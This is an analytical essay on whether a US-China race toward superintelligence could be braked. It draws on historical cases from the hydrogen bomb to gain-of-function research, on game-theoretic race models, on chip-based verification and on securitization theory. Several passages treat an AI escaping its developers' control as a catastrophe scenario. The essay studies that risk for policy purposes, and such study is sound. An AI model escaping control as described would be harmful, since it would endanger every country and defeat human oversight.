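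That October the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The Nuclear Museum quotes Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, as recalling that the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On August 5, about nine months after the crisis, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

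In September 1961, the year before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because countries could detect violations without inspections. Moscow rejected it. After the crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a similar limit, and negotiators finished the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. The crisis had made leaders willing to accept an earlier proposal, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

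The United States and the Soviet Union never tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again after signing the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. But to win the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty, Kennedy had promised comprehensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground tests continued for three more decades, and Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty did not impede weapons development.

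The treaty also reduced pressure for anything stronger, because it ended the most visible part of the arms race. Negotiators did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Hashim worried that Anthropic's draft bill would reduce pressure in the same way.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core but caused no major release of dangerous radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the accident led it to put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and how small equipment failures can grow into severe accidents. The commission also stopped issuing operating licences and did not grant another for full-power operation until August 1980.

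US reactor orders collapsed well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, falling from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and argue that the industry already had serious economic problems. Many people still believe the accident ended the growth of American nuclear power, and newspapers have often repeated this, as Koomey shows in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*.

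The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 259 reactors ordered and 124 cancelled by the end of 2003. If Hultman and Koomey's share applies to those 124 cancellations, utilities cancelled roughly 50 reactors before Three Mile Island and about 75 afterwards. The accident may have caused some of the later cancellations, but the same economic problems could also explain them.

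Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue the opposite, that the accident turned the public against nuclear power, halted the growth of the reactor fleet and stifled innovation. They attribute 2.3 million premature deaths to not replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power. They start from a national goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which was unrealistic even before the accident because utilities were ordering so few reactors. The fleet also kept growing for another decade as companies finished plants they had already started, and it peaked at 112 working reactors in 1990. The accident may have discouraged a recovery in orders, but it can't explain why they had already fallen so far.

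Regulation had also begun to tighten before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that made the government consider environmental damage other than radiation before licensing a reactor. This raised costs and added to a growing backlog of applications. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, protesters had learned enough engineering and law to identify faults in particular plants. The accident brought stricter rules and enforcement, but critics of nuclear power were already organized when it happened. In the 1990s a Republican Congress pushed back against the stricter approach.

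### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Biologists restrained their own research in the 1970s without waiting for a disaster. In 1972 and 1973 they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that an escaped bacterium could spread cancer-causing genes or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

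Researchers generally complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and some required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these ideas.

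The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was easy to keep because it lasted only about seven months and few laboratories could do the work. Those laboratories also had little money at stake, and most depended on the same few funders. The NIH guidelines that followed did not bind private companies, and Congress considered bills to extend them in 1977 but passed none. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

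There was a military rival, but the scientists did not know it. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union began a secret programme to apply the new genetics to biological weapons, partly inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization. If American officials had known about it, they might have found a moratorium much harder to accept.

### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

Scientists also paused some research on dangerous viruses years before COVID-19. In 2011 two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October the US government stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.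 It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposed experiments case by case.

The government acted faster after the lapses of 2014, which made nobody ill, than after COVID-19, which killed millions. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic viruses in China and certain other countries. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before it did, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful) until a new policy was ready.

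Uncertainty about the cause probably explains much of this. Investigators could identify the laboratories responsible for the mistakes of 2014. But scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, so defenders of the research could reply that nobody had shown it had caused the pandemic. This suggests that an AI disaster with a disputed cause could do less to bring about a brake than a small failure with an obvious one.

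### What the comparison suggests

The table compares the five cases. "Rival" means a military rival that decision-makers believed would gain from the technology.

| Case | How close the capability was | Event | Rival | Brake, and how long it took | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Unproven and probably at least three years away | First Soviet atomic test | Yes | None. Truman ordered the work to go on four months after announcing the test | There was no brake to hold |
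| Nuclear testing, 1962–63 | Both countries already had hydrogen bombs | Cuban Missile Crisis | Yes | Hotline after eight months, treaty after about nine | Yes, but tests continued underground |
| US nuclear power, 1979 | In commercial use for about two decades | Three Mile Island accident | No | A pause in licensing at once, then stricter safety rules | The pause ended within 17 months, and the rules lasted longer |
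| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | First experiments already done | No accident, only scientists' concern | None known | Voluntary moratorium about two years after the first experiments, NIH guidelines two years later | The moratorium held for seven months, and the NIH later relaxed the guidelines |
| Research on dangerous viruses | In use for at least eight years | COVID-19, of disputed origin | No | Narrow funding ban after about three years, wider suspension after five | Too early to say, but the 2014 pause ended after three years |

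Restraint seems harder to begin when there is a military rival. All three technologies that didn't involve one faced some kind of brake, while the only attempt to prevent a new weapon failed because of fear of the Soviet Union. But the longest-lasting ban, the test ban, was between the two greatest military rivals. It has held for more than sixty years, while the completed pauses in the three cases without a rival lasted from seven months to about three years.

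The test ban probably lasted because neither country had to give up much in the arms race. Both could keep improving their weapons underground, and each could detect an atmospheric explosion from a distance. In 1949 the advisers had also proposed giving up one weapon, the Super, while doing more work on others, but the Super was what the two countries were competing for. A rival therefore seems to hinder a brake most when the brake would remove the advantage that both sides want.

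By that standard, an agreement between the United States and China to report AI incidents could last, because both could follow it and keep competing. A limit on training or on recursive self-improvement is more like the proposal to forgo the hydrogen bomb. It would restrict the capability itself, and a secret breach in a data centre would be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

Nearly all the brakes came after the capability existed. The hydrogen bomb was the only case in which a government could have stopped a capability before anyone had it, and restraint failed there. Recombinant DNA comes closest to an early success, since when the brake came, scientists had done the first experiments but not yet the ones they feared most. These cases therefore offer no precedent for a successful ban on a capability that does not yet exist, such as superintelligence.

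The debate of 1949 also shows why early restraint is difficult. The General Advisory Committee said the only way to learn whether the Super would work was to build and test it. The advisers saw this as a reason not to start, while others wanted to find out. Hewlett and Duncan describe a State Department paper that recommended studying whether the bomb was feasible and deferring any decision to mass-produce it. At the final meeting, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had the deferral removed. A government that agrees to develop an AI system only to learn how dangerous it is could come under the same pressure to use it.

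Brakes came fastest where someone already had the power to impose them. The NRC could stop licensing reactors at once because Congress had created it in 1974, more than four years before the accident. In 2014, officials could withhold research money without a new law. These examples support Amodei's proposal to prepare, before the evidence is clear, for a quick response. Without such preparation, a response to AI could be too slow even if it took only about nine months, as the test ban did.

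Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and historians remember them partly because they led to dramatic arguments about restraint. Four of the five produced some brake, but if there were fifteen other dangerous technologies that nobody seriously tried to restrain, the rate would be four in twenty. The two nuclear weapons cases involve the same two rivals, so they are not independent evidence. The count also depends on what qualifies as success, since the test ban held but did not slow weapons development.

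A larger difference is that none of these technologies sped up its own development. A hydrogen bomb could not help design a better one. Smyth told Congress in January 1950 that the months of debate had not seriously delayed work on the Super. A longer wait would have set the United States back by roughly the length of the wait. With recursive self-improvement, a wait could set a country back much further than that, so its leaders would have more reason to refuse one. They would also have less time to reconsider than leaders had with the hydrogen bomb, when the test ban came almost eleven years after the first thermonuclear explosion.

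## Whether a shared danger stops a race or speeds it

In 1949 American officials worried about a Soviet hydrogen bomb, not about losing control of their own. An AI that escapes control would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals, so fear of it might give both sides a reason to stop. Researchers have tested this idea with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In some models a worse catastrophe makes restraint the sensible choice, while in others it makes no difference or speeds up the race.

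### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by reducing safety.

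A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The price is an extra risk of *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, or *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the price, which happens at

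*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster, 1 − *s*, therefore grows with the number of teams and with their enmity.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about its rivals. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. When *e* = 1, a losing team gets nothing, so the second team would give up almost all its precautions to win. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so with a lead of 0.3 it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

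The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own. Governments will probably know more about who is ahead as AGI approaches, so by this reasoning the last stage of the race could be the most reckless.

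But each team chooses its safety level only once and cannot bargain or respond to what a rival does. And because *e* stops at 1, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Most people would consider a disaster that might kill everyone worse than losing.

### How a catastrophe can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, lets the catastrophe be as bad as one likes and concludes that its size still doesn't slow the race. Two countries have nearly built AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. The model uses five quantities:

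- *V* is the economic value of AGI.
- *π* is the probability that AGI is safe when a country deploys it.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second. Tan expects it to be close to zero.
- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each country.
- *I* is what the first country has to invest.

On average, the country that deploys first gets

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

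and the other country gets

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A country wants to deploy first if the upper line is larger than the lower one. Both lines contain the same term for the catastrophe, because it harms both countries whoever causes it, so subtracting the lower line from the upper leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. Each country therefore tries to deploy first once *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

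*D* still affects whether deployment is worthwhile. The first country is better off than in a world without AGI only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), a threshold that rises with *D*. When *V* lies between the two thresholds, a country deploys AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

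Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's model, in which waiting gives no protection. A country that decides not to strike first will normally survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

The prospect of a larger catastrophe can speed up the race if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent. By its own estimate, going first lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and that reduction matters more the larger the catastrophe would be. The leaders most worried about a catastrophe could therefore race hardest. Tan thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk have justified their companies' work in this way.

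Tan also concludes that a warning shot would change little. It might convince leaders that *D*, the harm a catastrophe would do to each country, is larger than they had thought, but *D* doesn't affect who wants to go first. The incident would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs. One of the two ways Tan suggests is to have a developer post a large sum before deploying AGI and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to be collected before any catastrophe, because afterward there might be nobody left to collect it. To make a country take into account the full harm to both countries, the sum would have to be 2*D*, which no one could pay if *D* is the cost of global ruin. Smaller sums would still discourage haste.

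The other way is to share the prize. If the second country were guaranteed half the value, neither would gain by going first. Tan's formula for the share needed is (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*), which approaches one half as *D* grows.

Tan's conclusion about warning shots is too strong in one respect. If an AI escaped from its developers, leaders might learn that safety is harder to achieve than they thought, as well as that failure would be harmful. The first lesson would lower *π*, and halving *π* doubles the threshold that AGI's value, *V*, must reach before countries compete to deploy it. But this helps only if *V* is close to the threshold, and the value of a prize like world dominance would probably be far above it.

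A more serious limitation is that the model compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan assumes elsewhere that *π* rises with time spent on safety research. If both countries waited a year, the danger would fall, and *D* would be a good reason for both to wait. Tan leaves this option out because the model begins when the race is already under way. He contrasts the model with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, who study countries before a race starts and find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

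### The risk that a player adds

An example shows when the size of a catastrophe matters. Suppose a country's rival is already racing. Winning is worth 10 to the country, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe lowers its payoff by *D*. If both race, each wins half the time.

If there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe whatever the country does, the expected value of racing is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2*D*, or 4 − 0.2*D*. The expected value of pausing is −0.2*D*, so racing is better by 4 however large *D* is.

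Now suppose that joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 30 percent, perhaps because each side cuts more corners. Racing then gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.3*D*, or 3.5 − 0.3*D*, while pausing still gives −0.2*D*, so pausing is better when *D* is above 35.

When a player decides whether to race, the only risk that matters is the risk it would add. If joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, to 21 percent, pausing would be better only if *D* exceeded 395. So a country can be terrified of AI and still race if it believes that its own restraint would barely reduce the danger.

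A player is most cautious when it bears the whole risk of its own carelessness. In a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careful players earn 59 each on average. A careless player earns 121.6 against a careful one but may lose everything, while the careful player is unharmed. If the chance of that loss is above 51.5 percent, a player facing a careful rival does better by being careful too. Above 92.1 percent, being careful is better even against a careless rival.

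Each AI company adds to the danger but bears only part of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy all three, but each weighs only its own loss, a third of the total. If the labs in the model race, they go from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

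The labs' neglect of harm to one another explains only part of this difference. Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap in risk to the contest for commercial leadership, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. These figures depend on scenario inputs from the AI Futures Project and on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest why the White House Accord would not slow the labs. The accord audits their safety work but does not reduce what each lab gains from speed. Even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, the risk in the model would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

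### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about countries. In their model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. If the superintelligence stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. If the superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states get −*C*. Because *C* can be much larger than 1, losing control can be far worse than losing the race.

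A state that races and wins keeps control with probability *s*, which is 0.85 in the paper. The remaining 15 percent is the risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk but becomes less likely to win, by an amount that depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When *σ* is small, a modest advantage nearly guarantees victory. *Δ* is how far one state is ahead.

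With two equal states, *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. If its rival pauses, racing therefore raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12 percent (82 percent of 15 percent). If its rival races, joining raises the chance from about 12 percent to 15 percent. Racing adds four or five times as much danger when the rival pauses, so fear of catastrophe restrains a state much more in that case.

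Roussel and colleagues derive the exact cost at which a state prefers to pause. Let *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, which measures the boost from racing, and let *q* be the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*q* / (1 − *s*) − 1

and if the rival races, it should pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*q* / (1 − *s*) − 1

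For the two equal states, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. When *C* is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this stag hunt a trust game because the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the state behind races to overtake it. This happens, for example, when the lead is 0.2, slightly more than the boost from racing, and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

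The formulas also show how the room for a pause could change as superintelligence gets closer. These are the thresholds for two equal states:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |

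As AGI gets closer, states will probably become more confident that someone can build it, and they may think that winning matters more. That would move them from the top row toward the bottom one. Leaders would then have to consider a catastrophe about seven times as bad as they did before to remain as willing to pause. So they could become more alarmed without becoming more willing to pause, even in a model that favours restraint.

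Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite open letters, polls, the first AI safety summits and the new government safety institutes, and conclude that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people assume. But they hold the other quantities fixed, and those would probably change as superintelligence approached. Signatures and new institutes are also weak evidence of whether a president thinks losing control of AI would be two times or nine times as bad as winning would be good. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

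A "pause" in the model is closer to careful development than to a ban. A state that pauses can still win, and does so half the time if an equal rival also pauses. Under a real moratorium, nobody would collect the prize while the ban lasted, so states would have to give up more than they do in the model.

### Assumptions behind the disagreement

Whether countries race depends a lot on whether the winner takes everything, because countries that expect to do tolerably well in second place have less reason to gamble. In Tan's model, the value at which countries rush to deploy is five times as high when the second country's share is 40 percent as when it gets nothing.

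In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize, and they can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the gap widens. The firms race if the risk is low and keep to a safe pace without government orders if it is high. In between, either outcome can last.

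The firms do better by pacing together than by racing together when the hazard from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is the rate at which that profit falls as its rival's capability grows. This is the extra profit growth each firm would gain if both raced instead of keeping to the speed of safety research. *D* doesn't cancel out as it does for Tan, because a leading firm creates the danger by moving ahead and can limit it by stopping. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

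Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model each make a single choice, so they can use information only to judge how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms move repeatedly, so they can also use it to catch a rival breaking an understanding, and the prospect of being caught discourages cheating.

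Most of these models also assume that both sides agree on the danger, but real leaders may not. If one thinks *C* is 12 and the other thinks it is 1, the first will pause and the second will race, even though the first may have been right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It adds that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

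### Verification

When two countries would each pause if the other did, each needs a way to confirm that the other has paused. Tan thinks inspections would work best early on. A country that can confirm its rival is years from AGI has no reason to rush, so it can take the time to make its own system safe. Near the end of the race, inspections could backfire, because a country that learns its rival is about to deploy might release an unsafe system at once to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the prize.

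The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would focus on computer chips. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory, with help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to those facilities until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing. The United States and China could each run their own checks, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency.

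Checks on chips can show whether a country is breaking the rules without necessarily revealing how good its models are. They could provide the information that discourages cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while giving away less of the information that makes Armstrong's teams reckless. Scher and colleagues concede, however, that inspections could leak sensitive information. Algorithms are harder to inspect than chips, so the treaty would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as legal bans to stop research that makes training more efficient.

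An agreement between two countries would also be temporary if others stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

### The United States and China

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, but none of their commitments so far limits its development. In September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced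 no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

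The most specific commitment came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

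Unless two governments put a promise about how their armed forces use AI in writing, either can reinterpret it later, and inspectors have nothing to check. Because the promise covers only military use, both countries could also keep it and still race to superintelligence.

Competition continued in the same week. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two presidents holding hands and hugging briefly, with the disputes over chips unresolved. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation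 as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Chinese commentators also distrust American calls for restraint. After Amodei's September essay, several Chinese experts told the state-run *Global Times* that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson criticized "fear-mongering" and confrontation.

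A state newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But the experts' suspicion that a slowdown is a trick has some basis, because Amodei combined his call to slow down with a request for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese labs that copy American models. Ordinary American rhetoric about a race also makes the suspicion easier to believe.

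Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how this combination could defeat itself, because export controls that make it safer for the United States to slow down would also give China more reason not to. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, two equal states would each join a mutual pause if *C*, the cost of catastrophe, was above 1.6. If export controls gave the United States a lead of 0.2, it would be willing to join at any value of *C*, but China would join only if *C* was above 3.6.

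Of the models, the trust game seems to best describe what the two countries could face. Each does enough of the world's frontier development that its choice affects the danger, so the risk of catastrophe would still carry some weight in its decision. The gap between them is small, at 2.7 percent on the measure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that Qi cites. Washington still lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, which would be hard to explain if American officials thought second place was worth nothing. Tan's model would fit better if they came to think that and one country was about to deploy AGI.

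But a trust game requires both governments to fear losing control of AI enough to prefer a mutual pause to a race. American leaders' public statements suggest that they don't, and Chinese leaders have not shown publicly that they do. The two countries' racing so far is not evidence of which they prefer, because countries that would rather pause together also race when they don't trust each other. An offer to accept limits and inspections if the other side did the same would be better evidence of willingness to pause, but the public accounts of the September and November talks mention none. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

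The incident channel could still help. If American officials told their Chinese counterparts about an AI that had escaped control, both governments would judge the danger from the same evidence, and their estimates might converge. But an alert might also reveal how capable the AI was, so each side may report less than it knows.

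## Whether national-security framing removes restraint or supplies it

National-security officials have taken most of the US government's binding actions on frontier AI. In 2026 they held back models they considered dangerous, but they also punished a company for limiting military use of one. Both camps expect AI to be treated more as a security matter as AGI approaches, so a forecaster needs to know which kinds of brake this makes more likely and which it makes less likely.

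### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to American statements about AI. Securitization starts when someone with authority declares that something valued, usually the nation, may not survive a threat. If an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim, the speaker can justify exceptional measures, such as acting in secret or skipping normal procedures. Securitization succeeds whenever the audience believes in the danger, even if the danger isn't real.

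The valued thing can also be humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritization for a danger so large that many countries organize their security around it. In 2023, the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that governments often fail to treat threats to humanity this way because great-power rivalry leads each government to put its own nation's survival first.

Whether policymakers see the nation or humanity as at risk can reverse the remedy they choose. A more powerful American AI is part of the defence if the nation is at risk, so the exceptional measure might be a crash programme to build one. But if the risk is to humanity, an American AI that escapes control is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and the exceptional measure might be a joint halt. Both views appeared in the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949, when Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "a danger to humanity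 as a whole" and Senator McMahon feared a Soviet lead.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish threats from risks. People who speak of a threat usually name an enemy and demand urgent action. People who speak of a risk look for the causes of possible harm and propose precautions, often through ordinary regulation. To see how Americans talk about AI, the researchers coded 25 texts from government bodies, scientific organizations, CNN and *The New York Times*, and counted which ideas appeared together. "Risk" came up much more often than "threat" or "adversary", so the fairest comparison divides each overlap by the number of times the idea appeared:

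| Idea | Times it appeared | Overlaps with "regulation" per 100 | Overlaps with "militarization" per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Threat | 383 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Adversary | 255 | 0.4 | 7.1 |

Speakers who had an adversary in mind almost never discussed regulation in the same passage, but often discussed military uses. "Catastrophic" overlapped with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". The scientific organizations mostly described a danger to humanity, while government departments' descriptions varied with their missions.

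Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk, within normal politics, because this leads to more lasting and cooperative policies. Their counts support only part of this, because they show which ideas appear together in speeches and reports, not which policies followed. The sample is also small, at 25 hand-picked texts.

### Looser safety standards

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military urgency could weaken restraint by changing risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which someone must act. Engineers developed these thresholds for nuclear power during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of the method, proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed.

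Starr had worked on the Manhattan Project and supported Truman's decision to use atomic bombs on Japan. But he thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a danger and let society decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West take this as evidence that an arms race does not force a country to abandon strict standards. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety groups of using the race with China to abandon such standards. In their account, people who stand to gain from military AI are setting the standards for it, without public debate and with vaguer tests than engineers apply to other dangerous equipment.

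The standards differ greatly, even in proposals meant to slow AI down. One of the pacing rules Gan compared would cap the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a month, or about 11 percent a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of death at that cap would be more than 1,100 times Starr's upper limit.

Khlaaf and West show that people use the race to argue for looser standards, but they do not measure whether the military's own thresholds have fallen. They focus mainly on unreliable AI in weapons and in systems that advise commanders, and they regard much talk of existential risk as speculative. A Pentagon that took all their advice would test its systems more carefully but would have no reason to slow the development of more capable models. Their best point for advocates of restraint is that caution also serves security, since careless adoption leaves the military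 with faulty systems that an adversary can exploit.

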